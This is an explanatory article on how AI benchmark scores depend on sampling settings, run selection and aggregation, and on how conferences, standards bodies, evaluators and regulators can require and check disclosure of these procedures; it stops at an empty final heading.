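# Enforcing disclosure of how AI outputs were sampled: checklists, model cards, evaluators and the EU Code of Practice

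## What a sampling procedure is and what enforcing its disclosure involves

The sampling procedure behind a published result is the number of outputs someone drew from a language model, the settings they used, how they combined the outputs and which ones they kept. The procedure matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so two honest people can put the same questions to the same model and publish different scores. A sampling disclosure is a written statement of that procedure. Scientific conferences and journals, AI developers, outside evaluators and the European Union can each require one, but they differ considerably in what they ask for and in what they can do if nobody supplies it.

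### Why outputs vary

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a raw score for every possible token, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. A *sample* is one output produced this way, either a single answer or the whole transcript of an agent that works through many steps with tools. A *run* is one pass of a model through all the items of a test.

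Several settings control how a model samples tokens, and the best known is *temperature*. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) explains that a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, while a temperature of 0 makes the model always pick the top-scoring token. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, a token limit caps the length of the output, and a seed sets the starting point of the random number generator.

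In practice, temperature 0 doesn't make outputs repeatable, though in theory it should. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the result, which is enough to change the model's next token when two candidates are nearly tied. When the engineers rewrote the code so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 texts were identical.

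This leftover randomness seems to matter more in longer tasks. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, treats it as minor, confined to the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. The effect is larger for agents, which work through longer tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents ten times each, at two temperatures, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems graded by automated tests. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread between runs and sometimes increased it. Two attempts at the same problem usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the problem. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model got through the first stage of a task in one run and scored zero on the same task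 in another.

Sampling settings also change a model's average score. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with nothing else changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simplified example of the effect, a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the model averages 67%. At temperature 0, it always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half and wrong where it was below, and its average rises to 75%.

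A rule that requires disclosure of only the temperature is already out of date for some models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, its Opus models since Claude Opus 4.7 reject any non-default temperature or top-p. Users instead choose an "effort" level, which governs how much the model thinks before and while it answers.

### Turning many samples into one score

With several samples per question, someone has to decide what counts as the model's score. The simplest choice is the average share of attempts that succeed, which researchers call pass@1. A more generous one is *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

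$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts therefore solves it at least once in ten attempts with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Both figures describe the same model, so reporting the 89% without mentioning the ten attempts is badly misleading.

Readers can't calculate the missing information themselves, because the formula holds for a single task and a test has many tasks of unequal difficulty. In one of the two set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If every problem had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been 88%. The measured pass@5 was 52.9%, because the agent couldn't solve many of the problems even with repeated attempts. It solved 15.5% of the problems on all five attempts, a measure known as pass^k. A writer could honestly report any of the three measured scores, and the highest is more than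 three times the lowest.

Estimating pass@k takes some care too. The standard method makes $m$ attempts at a task, counts the successes $c$, and computes the chance that a random choice of $k$ of those attempts contains at least one success:

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula, because this shortcut gives answers that are too low. If a model tries the 20% task only once, for example, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, and so is the shortcut's estimate for ten attempts. That estimate averages 20%, but the right answer is 89%. The standard method is also unreliable when $k$ is close to the number of attempts made, and Hariri, Samandar and colleagues show in *Don’t Pass@𝑘* that model rankings based on it are then unstable.

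*Majority vote*, or cons@k, scores the most common answer among $k$ samples as the model's answer. This makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be the one scored. On a yes/no question, a vote of five raises a 60% chance of a correct answer to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. *Best-of-n selection* draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one that ranks highest by some criterion, such as a second model's rating. People can also apply it to whole runs by running a test several times and publishing the top score.

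### A 500-question test, run five times

Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model gets 60% of them right on average. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about two runs in three score between 58.5% and 61.5%. The developer runs the test five times and publishes the highest score.

The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore be about $60 + 1.16 \times 1.5$, or 61.7%, a gain of 1.7 points with no change to the model. Reporting the best of ten runs would add 2.3 points, and the best of twenty would add 2.8. If another developer tests an identical model once, the first developer's published score will be higher about five times in six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best and five of them belong to the first developer.

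These numbers are realistic for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times, and it averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4. Its best run reached 26.4%. Papers often announce improvements of about that size. Scores on other tests vary less. *Jais 3* (2026) reports results for a family of Arabic-centred models, each run three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, although the standard deviation reached 4.2 on one benchmark. Readers can't tell from a score alone how much it varies between runs.

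The usual guard against over-reading a score is the *standard error*, which estimates how far repeated measurements would typically fall from the true value. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives it as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the score and $n$ is the number of questions. Here it is 2.2 points. A *95% confidence interval* is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 55.7% to 64.3% here. The method is designed so that 95 of every 100 such intervals contain the true value.

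NIST's *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes two true values that a benchmark score can estimate: a model's accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions and its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Only estimates of the second include error from the choice of questions. In the example, sampling contributes 1.5 points of error and the choice of questions about 1.6, which combine as squares to make 2.2. Averaging five runs reduces the sampling error to 0.7 but doesn't change the error from the choice of questions. The same five runs therefore support "60%, plus or minus 1.3" for these 500 questions and "60%, plus or minus 3.4" for questions of this kind. Both are correct, so readers can't tell which one an unlabeled error bar refers to.

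More runs will not remove the second part. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that on one coding benchmark repeated runs could narrow the wider type of interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. When the intervals were calculated properly, 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

An error bar doesn't expose selection either. The ordinary interval around the best-of-five score runs from 57.4% to 66.0%, which includes the true 60%, so nothing looks wrong. The interval describes errors that could fall on either side, but picking the best run always pushes the score up.

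### What a full disclosure states

A reader needs eight things to interpret a score.

1. **Model version.** The exact version tested, including whether its safeguards were on. Developers test several snapshots of a model during training.
2. **Number of items.** How many questions or tasks counted, and how many the tester dropped. ProgramBench, a coding test, has 200 tasks, and Anthropic scored its recent models on 166 of them after excluding 34 that it judged unreliable.
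3. **Attempts per item.** How many samples go into the score for one item within a run: one for a plain accuracy score, ten for pass@10.
4. **Number of runs.** How many times the model went through the whole test, counting runs that nobody published.
5. **Settings.** Temperature, top-p, token limit, seed and, where it exists, effort level.
6. **Aggregation.** Whether the score is an average, a pass@k, a majority vote or a judge's pick.
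7. **Selection rule.** How the tester chose the reported outputs or runs from all those produced. "We report every run" is a selection rule, and so is "we report the best".
8. **Uncertainty.** A standard error or an interval, how the tester calculated it, and which kind of accuracy it refers to. Groups of related questions need a correction, and Miller found that on one reading test the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

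For the 500-question test, the disclosure takes a couple of lines: the version, 500 questions, one attempt each, five runs, default settings at high effort, share of correct answers, highest run reported, and a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. From this, a reader can estimate that the true score is about 60%. Published reporting standards already include several of these eight items. One example is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological risk.

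Real disclosures can be nearly complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The score is an average over ten trials per task at maximum effort and default temperature and top-p, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The entry omits the seed and the token limit, and it does not explain how Anthropic calculated the standard error or which kind of accuracy it refers to. It also lacks a selection rule, because it does not state that these 660 trials were all the trials Anthropic ran. There is no sign that Anthropic ran others, but the reader has to trust that it didn't.

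### What enforcement consists of

It is fairly easy to get people to disclose the eighth item, because error bars make a result look careful. The seventh is harder, because the developer who reported the best of five runs loses 1.7 points by admitting it. Whether a disclosure requirement works in that case depends on five things.

Enforcing disclosure first requires a rule that asks for the right item. If the rule asks only for error bars, a developer who reports the best of five runs can comply in full without mentioning the other four. The rule also has to apply at a set moment, such as when a paper is submitted or a model is released, or developers can keep putting off disclosure. Someone then has to read the answers, because people filling in a form that nobody reads will write whatever is quickest.

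The fourth part, and usually the hardest, is being *able to verify* the answer. Suppose a reviewer doubts the 61.7% and reruns the test many times, getting an average of 60%. This is only weak evidence that the developer selected a high score, because an honest single run would score 61.7% or more about one time in eight. To tell luck from selection, the reviewer needs more than the score, such as records of every run. The last part is a *consequence* for a missing or false answer, large enough to outweigh what the developer gains by leaving it out.

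Five kinds of enforcer combine these parts in different ways. Machine-learning conferences have authors complete a checklist with each paper, and the one attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes guidelines on when authors may answer yes to a question about error bars. Journals can require papers to follow a reporting guideline before publication, and can correct or retract them later. Developers set their own rules for model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results, which they usually write on what McCaslin and colleagues call aggressive commercial schedules. Third-party evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, which tested Mythos 5.1, run or review evaluations of models they did not build. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, receives a confidential safety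 and security report, called the Model Report, on each covered model from developers that have signed the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice.

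## Writing a reporting requirement that can be checked

Under a rule to "state the number of runs", if a developer ran a test five times and writes "one", anyone with the run records can show that the answer is false. A rule to "report uncertainty suitably" has no single true answer, because somebody has to decide what counts as suitable, and in practice the developer decides first. Rules this loose are common. For example, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has one in its checklist question about error bars.

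Competent people disagree about what is suitable. NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. It compares several ways of calculating an interval, using results from 22 models. The ordinary standard error gives valid intervals for the wider universe but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. A more elaborate method, which estimates how difficult each question is, gives narrower intervals for the wider universe but relies on more assumptions. Two models can also differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider universe. A developer claiming that its model is better and a rival disputing that claim could therefore each choose a defensible interval.

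A checkable requirement replaces the word "suitably" with specific facts to report: a 95% interval, the formula used to calculate it, whether it accounts for the choice of questions, and how many runs went into it. Readers can then judge whether the interval fits the claim. A developer who writes "one run, no interval" has stated the facts, and although someone must still decide whether one run is enough, they can do so knowing what procedure was used.

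### "Not applicable" and "no, because"

Most forms let developers avoid answering, and "not applicable" is a risky answer to allow because readers often can't tell whether it's true. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this problem with STREAM, their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. It requires some details only "when applicable", and outsiders often can't tell when a developer has left out one that applies, so the omission may not affect the grade. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring a reason that readers can check, such as "Effort level: not applicable, the model has no such setting."

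"No, because" is more informative, as *FlyAOC* (2026), a test of AI agents that curate databases of fruit-fly research, shows. Repeated agent runs are expensive, since each task can involve many tool calls and paid access to a model. *FlyAOC* instead used bootstrapping on its existing runs, redrawing the set of genes at random many times and recalculating the score each time. It warned that the resulting intervals don't show how much a rerun would differ, and it described small gaps between models as patterns in the data without concluding that one model was better. A rule that accepts "no, because" should also require anyone who skips the repeated runs to limit their claims in this way.

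A developer can easily say that a comparison with human experts was too expensive, though. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers who leave one out because of cost include a rough estimate of that cost, which readers can then dispute.

### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a template for developers writing up an evaluation and a way for outsiders to grade the write-up. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. Five people then graded two real reports with a near-final version, and the team clarified the wording based on their comments. The team preferred specific questions, such as whether the report describes the question-writers' experience in the field, to questions that almost any sentence would satisfy, such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?"

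The standard has 28 criteria, most of which set a minimum and a fuller level. On these, a report gets half a point for meeting only the minimum and a whole point for also supplying all or most of the fuller detail. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns the whole point on every criterion. Everything has to be in one document, so a developer can't rely on a number that appears in the benchmark's original paper. The grade covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

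Criterion 3(iii) covers elicitation, meaning how testers bring out what a model can do. At minimum, the developer lists how it prompted the model, which tools and supporting software the model had, and the sampling strategy, such as best-of-n selection. The fuller level adds temperature and limits on tokens or time. It also calls for "a high degree of detail", which two graders could easily read differently. The sample answer describes an invented evaluation in which the testers drew five responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one. For questions that scored low at first, they drew up to three more responses with reworded prompts. A reader can see how the testers raised the score, but the sample answer gives no temperature. Since "all or most" of the fuller detail is enough, a real developer might also leave it out without losing credit.

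To earn the full point under criterion 4(i), a developer must report the most relevant summary statistics and justify the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. The maximum matters because a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer, and a single dangerous answer could do a lot of harm. In their invented example, the model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run.

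Criterion 4(ii) requires a measure of uncertainty and, at the fuller level, the number of runs *included in the reported statistics*. A developer who ran a test five times and published one of the runs could therefore truthfully write "one" and get full marks. Criterion 4(iii) helps a little, because the developer must report results under other major test conditions or state that it tried none. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking, but they add that a change of sampling strategy typically isn't enough to meet the criterion, and five identical runs don't change even the sampling strategy. To close the gap, the rule would have to require developers to report every run they started.

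STREAM has a sensible rule for details that could help an attacker. The developer can leave them out without losing marks if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them. Readers then know who has seen the details. The number of runs seems very unlikely to help an attacker, so this rule shouldn't excuse leaving it out.

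### Grading real reports with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard did, so the grades describe developers' habits at the time, not their compliance with it. On their best-documented tests, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None met the elicitation criterion. All three included some version of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

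The o3 report also shows that disclosing a test's format may not be enough for readers to interpret the scores. OpenAI said that it had used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of the report knew which format OpenAI had used, but had no way of knowing that it could hide a nine-point improvement.

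Grading took more judgement than STREAM's designers had wanted. For most tests, two of the three analysts graded independently, then all three met to settle disagreements, putting a few to a vote. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they still think reasonable people could grade differently. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable as long as the checklist asks whether a developer described its elicitation "in sufficient detail".

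### What government bodies recommend

Government advice tends to be looser. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft guide, AI 800-2, to public comment from January 30 to March 31, 2026. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against applying a result beyond its intended scope. Evaluators should also "consider" reporting results for each question alongside the overall score, so reporting only the overall score would not violate the guidance.

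The draft presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to this. The researchers, who had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They run each task five times and want evaluators to report how much results vary on each one.

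Suppose two models both average 60% on 500 questions. One always solves the same 300 and never solves the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every question. The two models look the same in a single run, but over five runs the first gets 60% of the questions right every time and the second only about 8%. A company can work around the first model's failures because it knows where they are. The researchers also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly, although they call their findings preliminary.

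Requiring multiple runs seems clearly right for claims of reliability, which a single run can't support. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because five runs cost about five times as much as one. Stating the number of runs takes only one line, so a rule can require that of everyone.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, published its *Best Practice* document in July 2026. The document builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft version. It advises third-party evaluators to run several trials per question and document the number, to document and justify the temperature and similar settings, and to name the metric and the method of aggregation. It also advises them to tune prompts and settings on different questions from the ones they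 use for the final score.

The network's most useful advice may be that evaluators should record which settings they tried and discarded, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. An outsider with these records could find out whether someone had published the best of five runs. However, evaluators can follow this advice without showing the records to anyone.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's post for the AAIMES Network, recommends disclosing the model version, the temperature and the prompts, and including confidence intervals in "almost all" evaluations. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. In the post's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. There is more than one accepted way to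 calculate an interval for a percentage, and the textbook standard-error formula gives 76% to 90% for the same result. The difference is small, but anyone trying to reproduce the published interval would need to know which formula was used.

| Document | Repeated trials | Settings | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Number of runs behind the reported statistics, at the fuller level | Sampling strategy at minimum; temperature and token limits at the fuller level | Interval or standard error, with the confidence level for an interval |
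| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | A choice that balances cost against uncertainty | Documentation of the protocol settings | Intervals or standard errors |
| Best practice, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Several per question, with the number documented | Documentation and justification of temperature, top-p and similar; effort level | An "appropriate" measure |
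| Canadian post, for the AAIMES Network | No specific request | Version, temperature, prompts | Confidence intervals in almost all cases |

These four documents bind no one unless they are adopted by someone with power over the developer, such as a journal, a customer or a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice does commit its signatories to reproducible evaluations, but reproducibility is itself a standard of adequacy.

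### Rewriting "scores 62% on a 500-question test"

Suppose a developer announces that its model "scores 62% on a 500-question test". Of the eight items a reader needs, this supplies at most one, the number of questions, and even that is doubtful because the developer may have dropped some of the 500. Several of the missing items cost nothing to add:

> Model M (version of November 3, safeguards on) answered 62% of the test's 500 questions correctly, with one attempt at each and none excluded. We used temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and no fixed seed. The model has no effort setting.

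Someone could check every statement in this version against a log. It still needs a measure of uncertainty, so the developer could add "plus or minus 4.3 points", the usual 95% interval for 310 correct answers out of 500. Most people would accept this as suitable, and everything in the announcement so far is true.

Then someone asks how many times the developer ran the test. The answer is five, with 292, 296, 300, 302 and 310 correct answers, and the developer had published the best run. An honest version has a different headline:

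> Model M (version of November 3, safeguards on) averaged 60.0% on all 500 questions of the test. We started five runs, with one attempt per question in each, and report all of them: 58.4%, 59.2%, 60.0%, 60.4% and 62.0%. We used temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and no fixed seed. The model has no effort setting. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the five runs. For questions of this kind, the 95% confidence interval is 56.6% to 63.4%. We calculated it from the standard error of the 500 per-question averages, treating the questions as unrelated.

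This covers all eight items in one paragraph. A developer who wants to report the 62% can write "62.0%, the best of five runs that averaged 60.0%", though few would want to publish that.

The requirement uses the word "started" because a developer who sees a run going badly and stops it halfway has selected results, just like one who finishes the run and hides it. The rule also needs to define a run, or developers will reclassify bad runs as debugging. One workable definition is any pass of the final model version through the test questions, finished or not. Developers would have to state a reason for each run they leave out of the average.

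### Long forms and short ones

The obvious complaint about detailed standards is that they are a burden to fill in and that nobody reads the result. About 18 of STREAM's criteria can apply to a single test, so a report on ten tests could need about 180 answers, although developers can state shared details once. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria take only a few sentences and that their three-page template might save time. They support the first claim with sample answers they wrote themselves, but the time saving is only a hope.

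The worry about readers is more serious. Reed and colleagues graded only three reports for practical reasons, and still ran so short of time that a single analyst did the initial grading of the Gemini report. If people who helped write the standard struggle to apply it, a volunteer reviewer with many papers to read is unlikely to try.

A short mandatory core avoids most of this. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do research, recommends a few items for every evaluation, including the intended claim, the data version and the scoring, and extra modules for particular kinds of task. The eight items in the rewritten claim would make a reasonable core for sampling, because nearly all of them are facts and a reviewer can quickly see whether any is missing.

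A short form has the drawback of showing developers what nobody will ask about. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming. The eight core items also do not cover the answer format, which was the fact that mattered in the o3 case. Longer standards such as STREAM therefore still make sense where a safety decision depends on the result and someone is responsible for reading the report.

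For everything else, the short core looks like the better choice, provided that it includes the number of runs started.

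## Checking whether a reported procedure is true and complete

Even if a rule requires developers to report how many runs they started, a developer who ran a test five times can still write "one". To detect this, someone else can do arithmetic on the published score, repeat the test, compare many scores at once, read the developer's records, or have the developer register each run before it starts. The early checks on this list take little effort and need little or no help from the developer, but they miss the most.

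### Arithmetic on the published score

On a 198-question test, 158 correct answers give a score of 79.8% and 159 give 80.3%, so no single run can score 80.1%. The average of two runs can, because 317 correct answers out of 396 round to 80.1%. A developer who reports 80.1% from one run has therefore reported something incorrectly, possibly the number of runs.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test* (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), introduced this check for psychology, where many published averages come from whole-number ratings. The checker multiplies the reported average by the number of answers, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of answers and checks whether the result matches the reported average. They searched 260 articles and found 71 that they could test, of which 36 contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data behind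 21 of these and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

The check quickly loses power as the number of answers grows. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, and one run of a 198-question test can produce 199 of them, so an invented score has about a one in five chance of passing. With two runs the chance is two in five, and with five runs almost any score passes. As a rule of thumb, the check is useful only when the number of questions times the number of runs is less than 1,000.

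This arithmetic can still help check real disclosures. Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on 66 command-line tasks, averaged over ten trials per task. If each trial is scored as a pass or a fail, 402 passes out of 660 give that figure. Five trials per task could also have produced it, but one to four could not. The arithmetic therefore supports Anthropic's statement that it ran many trials, but doesn't confirm that it ran ten.

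A checker also needs to know exactly how many questions a test contains, which can be hard to establish. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found only three whose stated size matched the released files. CyberMetric, for example, had a stated size of 10,000 questions, but its released file contained 10,180.

Averaging can also mislead a checker. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several averages that looked impossible. The researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, which doubled or tripled the number of answers and made some of the averages possible. An unreported second run can likewise make a benchmark score look impossible, so when a score fails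 the check, it is better to ask how many runs were averaged than to make an accusation.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) extended the idea to machine-learning papers that report several linked scores. The method checks whether any set of right and wrong answers could produce all the scores together. If none could, either a score is wrong or the checker has misunderstood the set-up. Such a mismatch can expose an undisclosed choice. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes their earlier analysis of more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in eye images. The analysis uncovered a flaw in how researchers handled the images' circular field of view, which biased the ranking of methods in almost all the papers.

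These checks, like any automated check of conference checklists, depend on what authors publish. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) ran statistics-checking software on 114 studies and found that about half reported their results too incompletely to cross-check. A disclosure rule can avoid this problem with almost no extra work by requiring the number of correct answers in each run.

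However, checking a score's arithmetic doesn't reveal whether the developer picked it from several runs. If a developer runs a 500-question test five times and publishes only the best run, with 310 correct answers, the reported score of 62.0% is still calculated correctly.

### Repeating the test

Suppose a developer claims 62% on 500 questions and a checker gets 57%. How suspicious that gap is depends on whether both used the same questions.

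If the two scores came from different questions, each has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which includes chance variation from both the run and the choice of questions. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.2^2+2.2^2}$, or 3.1 points. The five-point gap is 1.6 standard errors, and two honestly reported scores would differ by at least that much about one time in nine.

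If the questions were the same, an easy or hard set would have moved both scores equally, so that error cancels when the checker subtracts one score from the other, leaving only the variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each run, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}$, or 2.1 points. The same gap is now 2.4 standard errors, and a gap that large would happen by chance about one time in 50.

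Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the error from the choice of questions data noise and the error from sampling prediction noise. For a model's result $A$ on question $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Repeating a test on the same model doesn't change the model's chance of success on each question, so the difference between the two scores contains no data noise.

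The checker has to get the 1.5 points from somewhere. Taking the standard deviation of a few whole-run scores is the obvious method, but Wang found that it can be quite inaccurate and that results for individual questions give a better estimate. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and its answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of a run on $n$ questions is

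$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Asking a model the same question several times does not increase the number of questions tested. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of a 30-question mathematics test that one ranking service runs ten times. Treating the 300 answers as independent makes significance tests unreliable, so the analyst should first average the scores of the ten answers to each question.

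Even when a checker finds a convincing gap, its cause remains unclear. Publishing the best of five runs adds only 1.7 points on average in this example, so a five-point gap more likely comes from a different model version, prompt or grading method. A 1.7-point gap is too small to distinguish reliably from chance by repeating the evaluation. If the checker averages $m$ runs, the standard error of the difference is $1.5\sqrt{1+1/m}$, which never falls below 1.5 because the developer's published score is still a single run.

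Agents can be much harder to check. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one agent set-up on the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, a language model that rewrote its list of key points for each task every time. On this test, a five-point gap between two runs would be unremarkable, and reporting the best of five runs would add about six points to the score.

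A developer may also have tried many prompts or settings and reported only the one that did best. Repeating the test is unlikely to reveal this, because a prompt that suits the test will usually do well again, whereas a lucky run tends to fall back towards the average. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) warn in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that such a result can look reproducible even though the researcher chose the set-up for its result.

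In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether an irrelevant number shifts models' estimates, as it does people's. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported a human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias, and supported any of these results with working code.

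### When nobody can repeat the test

A failed repetition may have an innocent explanation, and a developer may have an equally innocent reason why nobody can attempt one.

Developers retire models, and some published scores come from snapshots that never went on sale. Vaccaro adds that a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and therefore wants researchers to record the exact version and the date they used it. If a model's weights are downloadable, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the file identifies the exact version. Other models can be retested only while their developers keep them available, so a rule that relies on retesting needs to require developers to keep the tested version available for some months.

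Agent results are hard to check when the scaffold is private. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions and decides when to retry. A checker who builds a different one is testing a different system. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results into one database. Every entry for an agent test lacked the agent's plan and its limits. More than 90% of all entries lacked the temperature, and a similar share lacked the token limit. An outsider could ask for these details, but a developer may regard the scaffold itself as a trade secret.

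Nondeterministic hosting can produce different transcripts from the same settings, even at temperature 0, so a mismatch doesn't show that the reported procedure is false. If developers removed that variation from their evaluations, as the Thinking Machines engineers did, a checker with the same model, scaffold and settings could replay a few transcripts and expect them to match token for token, which would be a much stronger check than comparing scores.

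### Looking for a pattern across many scores

A single score that is 1.2 standard deviations too high could easily be luck, but ten such scores are unlikely to be. Suppose a developer runs each of ten benchmarks five times and publishes the best run on each. The published scores will be, on average, 1.16 run-to-run standard deviations above the model's true means. If the developer had run each benchmark once and published every result, the expected average excess would be zero, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32 standard deviations. The selected scores are therefore about 3.7 standard errors too high, which would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 times.

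The calculation assumes that the errors on the ten benchmarks are independent and roughly normal, and that the checker knows how much each score varies between runs. The checker must also take every benchmark the developer reported, or at least choose them without looking at the scores. Above all, it assumes that the checker knows the true means. In practice the checker has to estimate them by repeating the tests, which weakens the evidence:

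| Benchmarks | True means known | Five repeat runs of each | One repeat run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

*Average excess from best-of-five selection, in standard errors.*

Published results rarely help in estimating the true means. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Reuel and colleagues didn't adjust this threshold for sampling error, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Even so, another organisation's score is an unreliable substitute for the true mean.

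Small differences in set-up between the developer and the checker are a serious problem because they can look like selection. If the developer's prompts are slightly better and add half a standard deviation to every score, an honest developer will appear 1.6 standard errors too high over ten benchmarks. A larger advantage would look just like picking the best run. Consistently higher scores therefore justify asking for the run records, but punishing a developer on that evidence alone would be unfair.

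A careful developer can also avoid creating the pattern by running all ten benchmarks five times and publishing the run with the highest average. That average is only about 1.2 standard errors too high, however many benchmarks there are. The developer also gains less, about half a point if every benchmark varies by 1.5 points between runs.

### Reading the logs

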